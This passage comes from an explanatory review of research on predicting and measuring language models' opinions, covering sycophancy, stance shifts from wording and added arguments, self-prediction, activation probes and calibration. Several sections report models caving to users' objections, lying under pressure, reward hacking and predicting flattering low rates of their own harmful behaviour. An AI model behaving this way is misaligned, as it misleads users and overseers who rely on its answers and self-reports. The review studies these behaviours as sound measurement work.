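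The method improved coverage. On a test where the highest possible average is 100, Qwen2.5-3B scored 16.6 with an ordinary prompt and 27.2 when the prompt asked for several perspectives. After training, it scored 46.7 even when the prompt didn't ask for them, and did better than GPT-OSS, a model with about seven times as many parameters.

But the reward gives equal credit for every perspective, whether most people hold it or almost nobody does. On eating animals, a response that listed omnivorism, vegetarianism and veganism would get full marks for coverage even if it didn't mention that omnivorism is the most common view among philosophers. The list of perspectives also came from a model rather than a survey of people. This kind of training could help with drawing up the options for an expert survey, but not with predicting the results.

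### Siding with the user

Models can also shift their answers towards the view that the user appears to hold, a tendency called sycophancy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute exactly what counts as sycophancy. A common test is to change only the user's stated opinion and see whether the answer changes.

Perez and colleagues ran early tests of this kind in 2022, on political, philosophical and research questions. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in those tests, large pretrained models already agreed with the user's stated opinion, and RLHF neither strengthened nor removed this tendency. A later rerun of the research questions on OpenAI's models found little or no sycophancy in base models and clear agreement with the user in those with later post-training.

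Yao and colleagues tried to resolve such conflicts by testing 13 versions of small open models, from base models to finished ones. They separated how much a suggestion influences a model from how firmly the model already holds its answer. If a model assigns 60% probability to its own answer and 40% to the alternative, its lead in log-odds is ln(60/40), or 0.41. At 95% to 5%, the lead is 2.94. A suggestion that shifts the log-odds by 1 toward the alternative would overturn the first answer but not the second, even though its influence is the same in both cases.

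In these experiments, two kinds of sycophancy had different origins. Every base model already shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Giving up an answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained one. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firm answers about as often as weak ones.

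Their questions were multiple-choice with known answers. On an open question, shifting towards an expert's opinion can be reasonable. Shifting after a bare objection is harder to defend, because the objection contains no new evidence.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 disputed topics, including abortion, pension reform, free will and the existence of God. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who supported a claim, opposed it or was undecided. In one set of five-turn conversations, the user kept asking for the model's opinion, and in the other the user argued for a side without asking. Another model then judged whether the final reply agreed with the claim. The table gives the share of topics on which a model agreed with the supporter and disagreed with the opponent.

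| Model | User asks for its opinion | User argues a side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3% | 7.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 31.6% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 86.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2% | 94.7% |
| Median of all 13 | 50.0% | 78.9% |

The second column probably overstates how often models changed their view, because the judge in those conversations checked whether the model conceded the user's arguments, and a model can grant that an argument is strong without accepting its conclusion. Only six of the topics were philosophical, and six others were matters of scientific consensus, such as whether the Earth is round. Most of the researchers work for Maritaca AI, which makes two of the models. Still, the gap between Haiku and Llama is far too large for these problems to explain, so a high rate of sycophancy is not inevitable.

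A model's default answer is a poor guide to how it will answer someone who has already taken a side. In the earlier informal tests, most models favoured veganism or vegetarianism when users stated no view. But in the study by Nogueira and colleagues, almost all of the large models agreed with the user on whether veganism is an ethical imperative, even when the user asked directly for the model's opinion.

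Researchers who use a model as a proxy should therefore keep their own hypothesis out of the prompt. They can also ask the question twice, once as a supporter and once as an opponent, and distrust any answer that changes.

### Why a neutral answer does not measure uncertainty

Developers can train a model to decline a contested question, survey the main views or commit to one, and can vary this by topic. They can also give a trained model written rules to follow when it answers. Dierking and colleagues count the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, as one such method.

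The models' behaviour is consistent with choices of this kind. Nogueira and colleagues observe that developers typically steer assistants to appear neutral on controversial issues, so an assistant asked about abortion often replies that, as an AI, it has no personal opinions. When asked directly, however, nearly all of the large models took the position that homeopathy doesn't work and that humans cause climate change. Someone has to decide which topics call for neutrality, and that requires judging what is reasonably in dispute.

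The RLHF formula shows why a neutral answer then carries so little information. Suppose that a base model supports view A 60% of the time, supports view B 30% of the time and surveys both views 10% of the time. Raters score the survey one point higher than either verdict, and β is 10. Training multiplies the odds of a survey by e^10, or about 22,000, so the trained model gives one 99.96% of the time. If the base model had instead supported A 89% of the time and B only 1%, the trained model would still give a survey 99.96% of the time, so we can't tell from its neutral answers how strongly the base model favoured A.

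Real models also become more neutral or less neutral without any change in the evidence. Llama 4 Maverick refused to engage in 29.8% of the conversations in which users asked for its opinion, but when users argued a side instead, no model refused in more than about 1% of conversations. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares how models judge an opinion independently with how they reply to the person who holds it. When replying to the person, GPT-5 took no stance in 23.5% of the cases where it had partly agreed in its independent judgement and 17.6% of those where it had disagreed.

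Some neutral answers may be a form of sycophancy. The types of sycophancy listed in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) include avoiding a stance by deferring to the user's judgement, and hedging on correct claims so as not to seem dismissive of people outside the conversation.

A firm answer is also a poor measure of certainty, because a 55/45 split among raters is enough to produce one. Asking the model for a probability, or for the share of experts who hold each view, at least addresses the right question, although post-training can distort those numbers too.

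## Studies that predict a model's answers

A forecaster who knows that a model supports a view in 70% of its replies can do no better than always predict support, and will still get about three in ten wrong. Forecasting the share of replies that support the view avoids this problem, but that share can change with the wording of the question, the answer options and any documents in the prompt.

### Wording and format

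*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues with several kinds of prompting, including prompts in different languages. The model's stance never changed in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue (55%). Mistral's model changed its stance on 19 of the 24 issues, while Grok-3-mini was the most consistent.

Larger models generally give more consistent answers, but *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) cites a test on World Values Survey questions in which every model was sensitive to paraphrasing and to the order of the options. Small models' answers can change drastically with the wording. In one part of *AfriSyCo* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered prompts that endorsed a particular answer and were written in Twi, a language spoken in Ghana. It chose the endorsed answer in 70.8%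 of 48 cases with the original wording and in 4.2% with a paraphrase.

Some of these shifts are reasonable, because new wording can change the question. Even a careful person might answer differently when an estate tax is called a "death tax". *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that politically loaded terms shifted models' stances towards the side that uses them. In open-weight models, which anyone can download, the average shift was 0.88 points on the study's scale. Building a contested assumption into the question shifted them more, by 1.22 points.

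The effect of loaded terms also depended on the response format. Among three closed models, it ranged from 0.16 to 1.01 points on multiple-choice questions, but only from 0.25 to 0.36 points in free text. Users rarely ask multiple-choice questions, so a forecast based on them may not accurately predict what users will read.

Whether a model states a view depends on how the user raises the topic. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) compared five kinds of prompt on eight models. The models stated their own views least when the prompt asked what experts agree on or what range of opinions exists. A confident claim from the user drew out views nearly as well as an explicit request for the model's opinion, and better with some models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a neutral prompt, most models took positions without using phrases like "I think", so a researcher who counted only first-person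 statements would miss these positions.

A model's general leaning is easier to predict than its answer to one question, because the effects of wording partly cancel out when averaged across many answers. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote for or against parliamentary motions. Rewording the prompt flipped some votes, mostly in smaller models, but the models' overall political positions stayed much the same.

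### Adding arguments to the prompt

Many AI systems search the web before they answer, so a forecaster may also have to anticipate what the systems will find. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) measured how arguments in the prompt affected the stances of nine models. It took 107 disputed questions from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, along with about a thousand arguments written by people. The questions ranged from gun control to whether golf is a sport. Each prompt described an issue neutrally and told the model to choose between two positions.

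The models first answered each question without being given any arguments, 15 times in each of six wordings. They then answered when given arguments for only one side, three arguments for one side and one for the other, and equal numbers for both sides. Five models, including Claude Opus 4 and Llama 3.1 405B, answered all 107 questions. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini answered only the ten on which the other five disagreed most.

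In 38.6% of model-question pairs, the model took the same side in at least 95% of its replies when given no arguments. Reading arguments could change a model's stance. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues, but it favoured removal every time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against it.

A single opposing argument sometimes changed a model's answers sharply. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, it always judged the law negatively. When it also read one argument in favour, it judged the law negatively in only 6.7% of replies. Eight of the nine models had at least one question on which a single dissenting argument moved the result by more than 50 percentage points.

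But such reversals were not typical. Triedman and Shmatikov scored each model from 0 to 100 on how far its answers moved when arguments flipped its majority view, giving more weight to flips caused by balanced arguments. Judging by their worked example, a model would score 33 if it was unanimous at first, always followed the side with more arguments, and kept its original view when both sides had the same number. Across all 107 questions, the five models scored between 5.2 and 7.1. A forecast based on a model's default answer will therefore often still be right after the model searches the web, but it is hard to tell in advance when it won't be.

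Claude Opus 4 also stopped refusing to take a side when the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones. Without them, it refused in 83.3% of its replies on gun control, and in more than 30% of its replies on 19 questions. Someone who tested only the bare question would therefore wrongly expect Opus 4 to stay neutral when a web search had added arguments to the prompt.

Triedman and Shmatikov report that arguments had similar effects on different models, with a median correlation of 0.722 between models in the same family and 0.511 between families. But they correlated the final shares of support, not the changes each argument caused. Arguments in favour generally raise support and arguments against lower it, so the models' results would be correlated even if different arguments on each side worked best for different models.

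### Asking a model to predict itself

The easiest way to forecast a model's answers might be to ask the model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well nine models from six companies predict their own behaviour. They ran the three most capable models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without reasoning, for a total of 12 configurations.

Nine tests covered behaviour such as lying under pressure, treating applicants differently by race or sex, and breaking an airline's rules when a customer insists. Each test measured behaviour under several conditions. In the sycophancy test, the conditions were exam subjects, and the researchers measured how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user insisted on another. They then correlated the predicted and measured rates across conditions. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions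 rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 means that they are no help. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in on any subject, so its predictions couldn't show on which subjects it was more likely to.

| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model's description of itself, given a summary of the situation | +0.04 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
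| Model's prediction about itself, given its record under other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4's prediction, given the same record | +0.28 |
| Model's prediction about itself, given the exact test items | +0.24 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact items | +0.35 |
| Cross-model mean (other models' measured behaviour) | +0.53 |

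Models predicted better when given more information, but not when asked about themselves specifically. Given the exact items in the prompt, they did about as well when asked about "capable AI agents in general" as when asked about themselves. Their predictions about themselves also fitted other models' behaviour nearly as well as their own (+0.25 compared with +0.27). Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned from text what AI assistants are generally like, and have little specific knowledge of themselves.

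The cross-model mean did best, without consulting the model being predicted. The comparison is uneven because the mean uses other models' measured results under the same conditions, and the models predicting themselves did not have those results. The mean also failed on some tests. Its correlation was +0.89 for reward hacking (here, choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points) and +0.83 for exam accuracy, but −0.09 for breaking the airline's rules, where there were only seven conditions.

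To see how much there was for a model to know about itself, Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of the variation in each test that is specific to one model:

1 − (*r*/*c*)²,

where *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the cross-model mean, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, since models find the same subjects hard, and reached about 0.97 in the airline tests. When behaviour is that specific to each model, other models are of little use for predicting it.

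Models also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The most capable models were not detectably better at describing themselves. Training four models on records of their own behaviour improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before training.

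These tests measured behaviour rather than opinions, so the correlations don't show how well a model would predict its own views. Predicting a view should be much easier in one respect than predicting how often the model will break a rule in a long conversation, because a model that can see the question can answer it. But asking "What would you say if someone asked you whether eating animals is wrong?" also rewords the original question, and rewording can change the answer.

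The method of checking does carry over. Researchers should compare a model's prediction about itself with what they would have guessed from other models. If nine out of ten earlier models chose physicalism about the mind, a new model does not show self-knowledge by correctly predicting that it will too. The flattering bias may also carry over. A model might predict that it will stay neutral on abortion because neutrality sounds proper for an assistant, and then take a side when a user pushes. Nobody should rely on such a prediction without testing it.

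### Forecasts from inside the model

While a model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that contain clues about its reply. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, had Llama 3.1 8B explain its reasoning before choosing an answer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the choice from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The probe made a prediction only when its confidence was above a level that had given about 90% accuracy on separate examples. On average across eight sets of multiple-choice questions, it was confident enough to predict the model's choice on 37% of questions.

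Probes could also predict whether the model would decline to answer. They made a prediction for 83% of prompts in a mixture of harmless and malicious requests, and for 44% and 15% in two mixtures of answerable and unanswerable questions, which are closer to open questions. At least 90% of these predictions were right. Fewer than a thousand examples were often enough to train a probe. Probes did somewhat worse when the model's replies were long, as they often are for open questions.

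He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, predicted a model's average activations over a whole reply, and how much those activations would vary if the model answered again. A probe, by contrast, predicts one label chosen in advance. They trained their predictors on 500,000 prompts, with four replies to each from Qwen3.5-9B. One of the predictors ranked prompts by variability fairly well, with a correlation of 0.83 on prompts like those in its training data and 0.61 and 0.68 on two other sets. It might therefore help identify questions that a model answers inconsistently, without the need to sample several replies to each.

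Activations vary with a reply's style and subject as well as its stance, so two replies that defend the same view could have very different activations. The predictors also overestimated the variance by 30% to 96%. Activations from an older model, Qwen2.5, predicted those of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 almost as well as the newer models' own activations did. But He and Jiralerspong trained those predictors on the newer models' replies, so this approach can't forecast an unreleased model.

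Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained a copy of such a model to read the reasoning from a single run and predict how often the original would give the same answer if run again. They produced the training data by running the original ten times on each prompt. They trained another copy to predict how much the answer would change if part of the prompt were removed, which is useful for checking whether an answer depends on the prompt's wording or the arguments it includes.

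Levy and colleagues tested two small models on mathematics, logic and factual claims. The trained forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same working, so the text contains clues that ordinary reading misses. The forecasters did well only when they started from the target model's own weights (its learned parameters). On an open question, a model may write equally good working for either side, which could make its consistency harder to predict.

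### Extrapolating to rare answers

Some answers are too rare to appear in a small test. A model that nearly always presents both sides of a dispute might endorse an extreme position once in several thousand conversations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict rare harmful responses before any have occurred. They estimate the probability *p* that the model gives a particular harmful response to each test prompt, then examine how the highest *p* grows with the number of prompts.

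They found that −log *p* for the riskiest prompt tends to shrink by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is 0.001 among 100 prompts and 0.01 among 1,000. Then −log₁₀ *p* has fallen from 3 to 2, which is a drop of one third. If it falls by a third again, to 1.33, the highest probability among 10,000 prompts will be 10^(−1.33), or about 5%. After another drop of a third, it will be about 13% among 100,000.

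Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a given answer among 90,000 prompts, and 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer about an answer that has never appeared, but too rough to predict which common view a model will state. The test prompts must also resemble those that users will send.

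| Method | What it requires | Who can use it before a model's release |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-model mean | Other models' answers to the same question | Anyone |
| Self-prediction | Ability to question the model | Its developer |
| Probe on activations | Internal access; often under 1,000 examples | Its developer |
| Forecast of a reply's activations | Internal access; several replies to each of many prompts | Its developer |
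| Forecaster trained on reasoning | The model's weights; about ten runs per prompt | Its developer |
| Extrapolation to rare answers | Probabilities of responses, from repeated sampling or the model's token probabilities | Its developer |

Even the developer can't use the last five methods until it has trained a version of the model. Anyone predicting the answers of a model that doesn't exist yet has to rely on its resemblance to earlier models.

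### How alike models' opinions are

Freeborn found that models often agree with each other on philosophical questions, but the evidence from other subjects is more mixed. When the prompt contained no arguments, the five models that answered all 107 of Triedman and Shmatikov's questions were within 10 percentage points of each other on 26 of them. On 12 others, at least two models were more than 80 points apart. For example, Claude Opus 4 was the only model to strongly oppose school uniforms. The mean of the models' answers would have predicted each model's answer very well on the 26 questions, but would have been far off for at least one model on each of the 12.

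Models seem to be more alike in their broad values. In June 2026 The Economist gave 25 models the World Values Survey, a questionnaire that researchers have used in over a hundred countries, and placed them on a map. One axis runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to tolerance and self-expression. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), all but one of the models fell in the self-expression half of the map, two of them beyond Sweden. The exception was Talkie, a model trained on text published before 1931.

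Within that half, the models were reportedly far apart. DeepSeek R1 was close to GPT-4o, an American model, but a long way from DeepSeek V4 Flash on the religious–secular axis. We could therefore be fairly confident in predicting which half of the map a new model will fall in, but its exact position would be much harder to predict. Each position also combines answers to several questions, so two models in the same place may disagree about some of them.

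The nationality of the company behind a model seems to affect its answers less than one might expect. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models on moral foundations and the World Values Survey with those of thousands of people in both countries. It found that the Chinese models' answers also reflected American values. Coming from the same company also made little difference to how similarly two models answered Gürdal and Torul's economic questions.

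There is little evidence on how much a model's opinions change between versions. The distance between the two DeepSeek models suggests that a new version can differ a great deal from an older one. In Gürdal and Torul's results, Grok 4.1's match rate with the economists was almost 14 percentage points below Grok 4's, so the two models' answers must have differed on at least that share of propositions. The true figure could be much higher, because any new matches would have offset some of the lost ones. But each model answered only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

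### A worked forecast

Suppose researchers plan to ask a company's next model to choose between omnivorism and "vegetarianism or veganism", and want to predict its answer. They have asked 15 earlier models the same question in the same words. Twelve chose vegetarianism or veganism, and three chose omnivorism. The researchers also think there is a 20% chance that the new model will decline to choose. These numbers are invented.

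The simplest estimate is that the new model, if it answers, has a 12 in 15 chance of choosing vegetarianism or veganism. But with so few models, it is safer to pull the estimate towards the middle. A standard way to do this, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary model to each side, which gives 13/17, or about 76%. The forecast is then

- vegetarianism or veganism: 0.8 × 13/17 = 61%
- omnivorism: 0.8 × 4/17 = 19%
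- declines to choose: 20%.

With more than two outcomes, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors for all of them, so it runs from 0 to 2. If the model chooses vegetarianism or veganism, the score is

(1 − 0.61)² + (0 − 0.19)² + (0 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.23.

If the model chooses omnivorism, the score is 1.07, and if it declines, 1.05. Someone who knew nothing and gave each outcome a one-third chance would score 0.67 whatever happened. If the researchers' probabilities are accurate, their expected score is 0.55, only a little better. They would need to forecast the answers to many questions to show that their method works. Even then, they would have shown only that they can predict the model, not that its answers are evidence about the ethics of eating animals.

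The calculation treats the 15 models as 15 separate pieces of evidence, and they probably aren't. Suppose they come from five companies, with three models from each, and that models from the same company always agree because they share training data and raters. The researchers have then really seen five answers, four on one side and one on the other. Laplace's rule now gives 5/7 instead of 13/17, and the forecast becomes 57%, 23% and 20%. In general, if *n* models come in groups of *m*, the effective number is about

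*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between models in the same group, beyond what all models have in common. With *ρ* = 1 the 15 models count as five, and with *ρ* = 0.5 they count as 7.5.

The correction is small here, but it matters more when the earlier models are unanimous. If all 15 had chosen vegetarianism or veganism, the next model, if it answered, would have a 1/17 (6%) chance of choosing omnivorism. If the 15 counted as only five, the chance would be 1/7 (14%). Gürdal and Torul's figures suggest that a model's company makes little difference on economic questions, so the effective number of models there may be close to the actual number.

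Influences that all the models share, such as the same public web text, make the forecast worse only if the next model doesn't share them. For example, fifteen models trained on the modern web would have been a poor guide to Talkie's answers. If the next model comes from the one company whose models chose omnivorism, the researchers should probably give that company's earlier models extra weight.

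The 20% chance of declining may be the weakest part of the forecast. In Triedman and Shmatikov's tests, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on some questions in most of its replies, while the other models refused 0.2% of the time on average. A developer can also change its rules about contested topics between versions, or even without retraining the model. Raising the chance of declining to 50% would lower the forecast to 38% for vegetarianism or veganism and 12% for omnivorism, even with the same evidence from the 15 earlier models.

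## Confidence and calibration when there is no answer key

The researchers in the worked forecast can score their 61% forecast as soon as the new model answers, but nobody can score a model's 61% probability for physicalism in the same way, because there is no answer key. Anyone who relies on the model's answer still needs to know how far to trust its stated confidence.

### What the scores need

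A forecaster is calibrated if the claims they rate 70% likely turn out true about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones. For a single yes-or-no question, it is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) notes that probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 make the same prediction with very different confidence. If the event happens, they score 0.20 and 0.0025. If it doesn't, they score 0.30 and 0.90.

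Suppose A, B and C forecast the same ten events, and five happen. B and C sort the events into the same two groups of five. Four events in the first group happen, and one in the second.

| Forecaster | First group | Second group | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.16 |
| C | 99% | 1% | 0.19 | 0.196 |

A is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which events are more likely. C is badly overconfident and still gets a better Brier score than A. A good Brier score therefore doesn't show that someone's probabilities are well calibrated, which is why *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) also reports calibration error.

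The Brier score also rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has probability *p* but reports *q* has an expected score of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* = *p*.

All of this requires knowing *y*. If a model gives a 70% chance that one poet composed the *Iliad*, its score is either 0.09 or 0.49, and we may never find out which. We also can't use the model's own probability to estimate the score. The expected score would be *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 for a model that says 70% and a perfect 0 for one that says 100%, so this method would reward overconfidence. On the ethics of eating animals, philosophers even dispute what would make *y* equal 1.

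### Questions that have since resolved

The closest substitute is a question that was open when someone asked it and has since resolved. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* gives the example of a question from 1 July 2026 about whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The Office for National Statistics published the answer on 13 August.

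As with the economic forecasts, the question must date from after the model's training cutoff, and a web search must not turn up later pages. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested predictions of scientific results on 500 questions. For one group of answers, the Brier score was 0.391 without web search, 0.125 with it, and 0.356 when the search had a date cutoff. Most of the apparent improvement probably came from finding the published result. Without search, the models scored worse than 0.25 in at least ten groups of answers, so they would have done better by always stating 50%.

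Models have done much better on current events. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and 0.102 for a preview version of Grok 4.20 a year later. The superforecasters were still 0.017 ahead of the best models.

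The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, by July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the best system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results do not show that the systems and the superforecasters performed equally well.

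The superforecasters' predictions are also old. They date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with models that answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported Brier scores of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI on questions taken from prediction platforms. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on those questions too.

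Another of Good Judgment's objections matters more for open questions. When GPT-4.5 was given prediction-market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. A model that copies a well-calibrated market will be well calibrated without any judgement of its own, but a question such as whether numbers exist has no market price to copy. It isn't known how much the newer systems copy market prices.

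Results from live contests agree with those from ForecastBench. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* reports that in the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters on the website Metaculus beat a team of the best bots by about 20 points on the site's head-to-head measure (95% confidence interval 11 to 29). Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

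Before that result, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning the summer cup at 15%, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Their Brier score on that question was 0.72, but one surprising result is weak evidence of bad calibration, because calibration is a property of many forecasts together. Events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven.

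### Training can spoil calibration or improve it

In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the model's calibration error on multiple-choice exam questions rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after. This result still shapes what people expect of models' confidence. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) compared models of that generation with human trivia teams on questions whose clues became steadily easier. Teams could interrupt as soon as they felt sure. The models were more accurate overall, but the humans were better calibrated. GPT-4 and GPT-4o interrupted with wrong answers much more often than the human teams did, especially early on.

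Post-training can also improve calibration. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes models trained with rewards for accurate probabilities, using the Brier score and several similar rules. On 965 questions kept out of training, every trained version had a lower Brier score and a lower calibration error than the model it started from. The effect of training on calibration therefore depends on what the training rewards. Training a model to produce answers that people like doesn't specifically reward accurate probabilities.

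This kind of training requires questions with known outcomes, so it can't directly correct a model's confidence about the *Iliad*. Good calibration on those questions may or may not carry over to questions without known outcomes.

### Slower questions

Most tournament questions resolve within months, while many open questions in science and philosophy have been open for decades. Mathematical conjectures are more like those open questions, and a model's probability for a conjecture could be scored once someone found a proof or counterexample. But mathematicians probably settle the easier conjectures first, so good scores on those might overstate how well the model would do on harder ones. The model must also give its probability before anyone, including the model itself, finds a proof, because its confidence afterwards is no longer a forecast.

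A model trained only on old text would allow a test over a longer period. Researchers could ask Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, whether the continents move. Geologists disagreed about this in 1930, but by the end of the 1960s they largely agreed that the continents do move. A few hundred such questions would show whether the model's confidence was justified on disputes that took a generation to resolve.

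Two things could spoil the result. Anyone choosing the questions today knows how they turned out, and might pick disputes that look important only because the outsiders won. A list from the period, such as the open problems named in textbooks from 1930, would be fairer. Modern text could also leak in through post-training, for example if a current model wrote the examples of good answers. Even without these problems, the result would describe a model trained on much less text than current ones.

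### Confidence where experts divide

When there is no outcome to compare a model's answer with, a survey of people's opinions may still be available. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that on questions with several valid answers, a model's output should be calibrated to how often people hold each opinion. This applies to words such as "most" as well as to numbers. By this standard, "most philosophers accept or lean towards moral realism" is well calibrated, since 62.1% do, but "most philosophers are nominalists about abstract objects" is not, since only 41.9% are.

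This tests a model's claims about a field. The model's confidence in its own answer is separate, but we can check whether it falls when experts disagree. In the economics study, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence clearly fell, while Grok 4.1's hardly changed.

When experts disagree because the evidence is weak, a drop in a model's confidence is a good sign, but it shows only that confidence moves in the right direction, not that its level is right. A model that is 99% confident when experts agree and 90% confident when they are evenly split would pass this test, although 90% is probably far too high for most evenly split questions. The test also can't detect an error that the whole field shares.

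Models more often express confidence through wording than through numbers. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included hedging in a test of automated methods for finding patterns in a model's behaviour. Gemini 3.5 Flash looked for contested topics on which GPT-4o mini answered without hedging words. Gemini proposed a pattern, wrote questions to test it, and used a program to check the answers for a list of hedging words. A pattern counted if more than a third of the answers contained none of them. The researchers then retested each pattern with 100 new questions.

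Their best method found about 12 patterns per run that passed the second test. This shows that GPT-4o mini often failed to hedge on some contested topics, but not that it generally did so. Spreading the same number of questions evenly over a fixed list of topics produced no patterns that passed the second test. Asking GPT-4o mini to describe its own habits produced an average of 7.5 proposed patterns per run, of which fewer than one passed.

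Madras and colleagues describe the task as a test of whether models adjust their uncertainty between controversial and settled claims, but they report hedging results only for controversial ones. Testing this requires results for both. Suppose one model hedges in 70% of its answers on controversial claims and 20% on settled ones, while another hedges in 70% of both. The two would get the same result on controversial claims, even though only the first model's hedging would help a reader judge whether a claim is in dispute.

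Counting words is also a crude measure. "Historians dispute the cause" acknowledges disagreement, but a program would miss it if "dispute" was not on its list. "It may be worth noting that" contains "may" but expresses no doubt. Because developers can train a model to sound neutral on selected topics, even a clear difference in hedging between contested and settled claims might reflect a policy about sensitive subjects. Including disputes that are not sensitive, such as what caused Bronze Age states to collapse, would help check for this.

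### Coherent probabilities

We can find some errors in a model's probabilities without knowing the right answer. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1, and "A and B" can't be more likely than "A" alone. If a model gives physicalism a probability of 0.7 in one conversation and its negation 0.5 in another, the two add up to 1.2, so at least one must be wrong.

We can improve these numbers without knowing whether physicalism is true. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.6 and 0.4, which lowers the sum of the two squared errors from 0.34 to 0.32 if physicalism is true and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it is false. More generally, for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set with a lower total Brier score whatever the truth is.

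A model's probabilities should also fit its choices. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four medical tasks: diagnosing structural heart disease, diagnosing diabetes, assessing children with a fever, and assessing children with persistent crying. They used Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1, and GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, minimal and high, for a total of 16 combinations of task and model. For each of 200 cases per task, they asked the model for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. They repeated this five times.

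One of their tests checks whether a model's stated probability includes all the relevant information the model uses to make its decision. Suppose a model gives patients in two groups a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses it only in the first group. If heart disease is actually more common in the first group, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probability left out.

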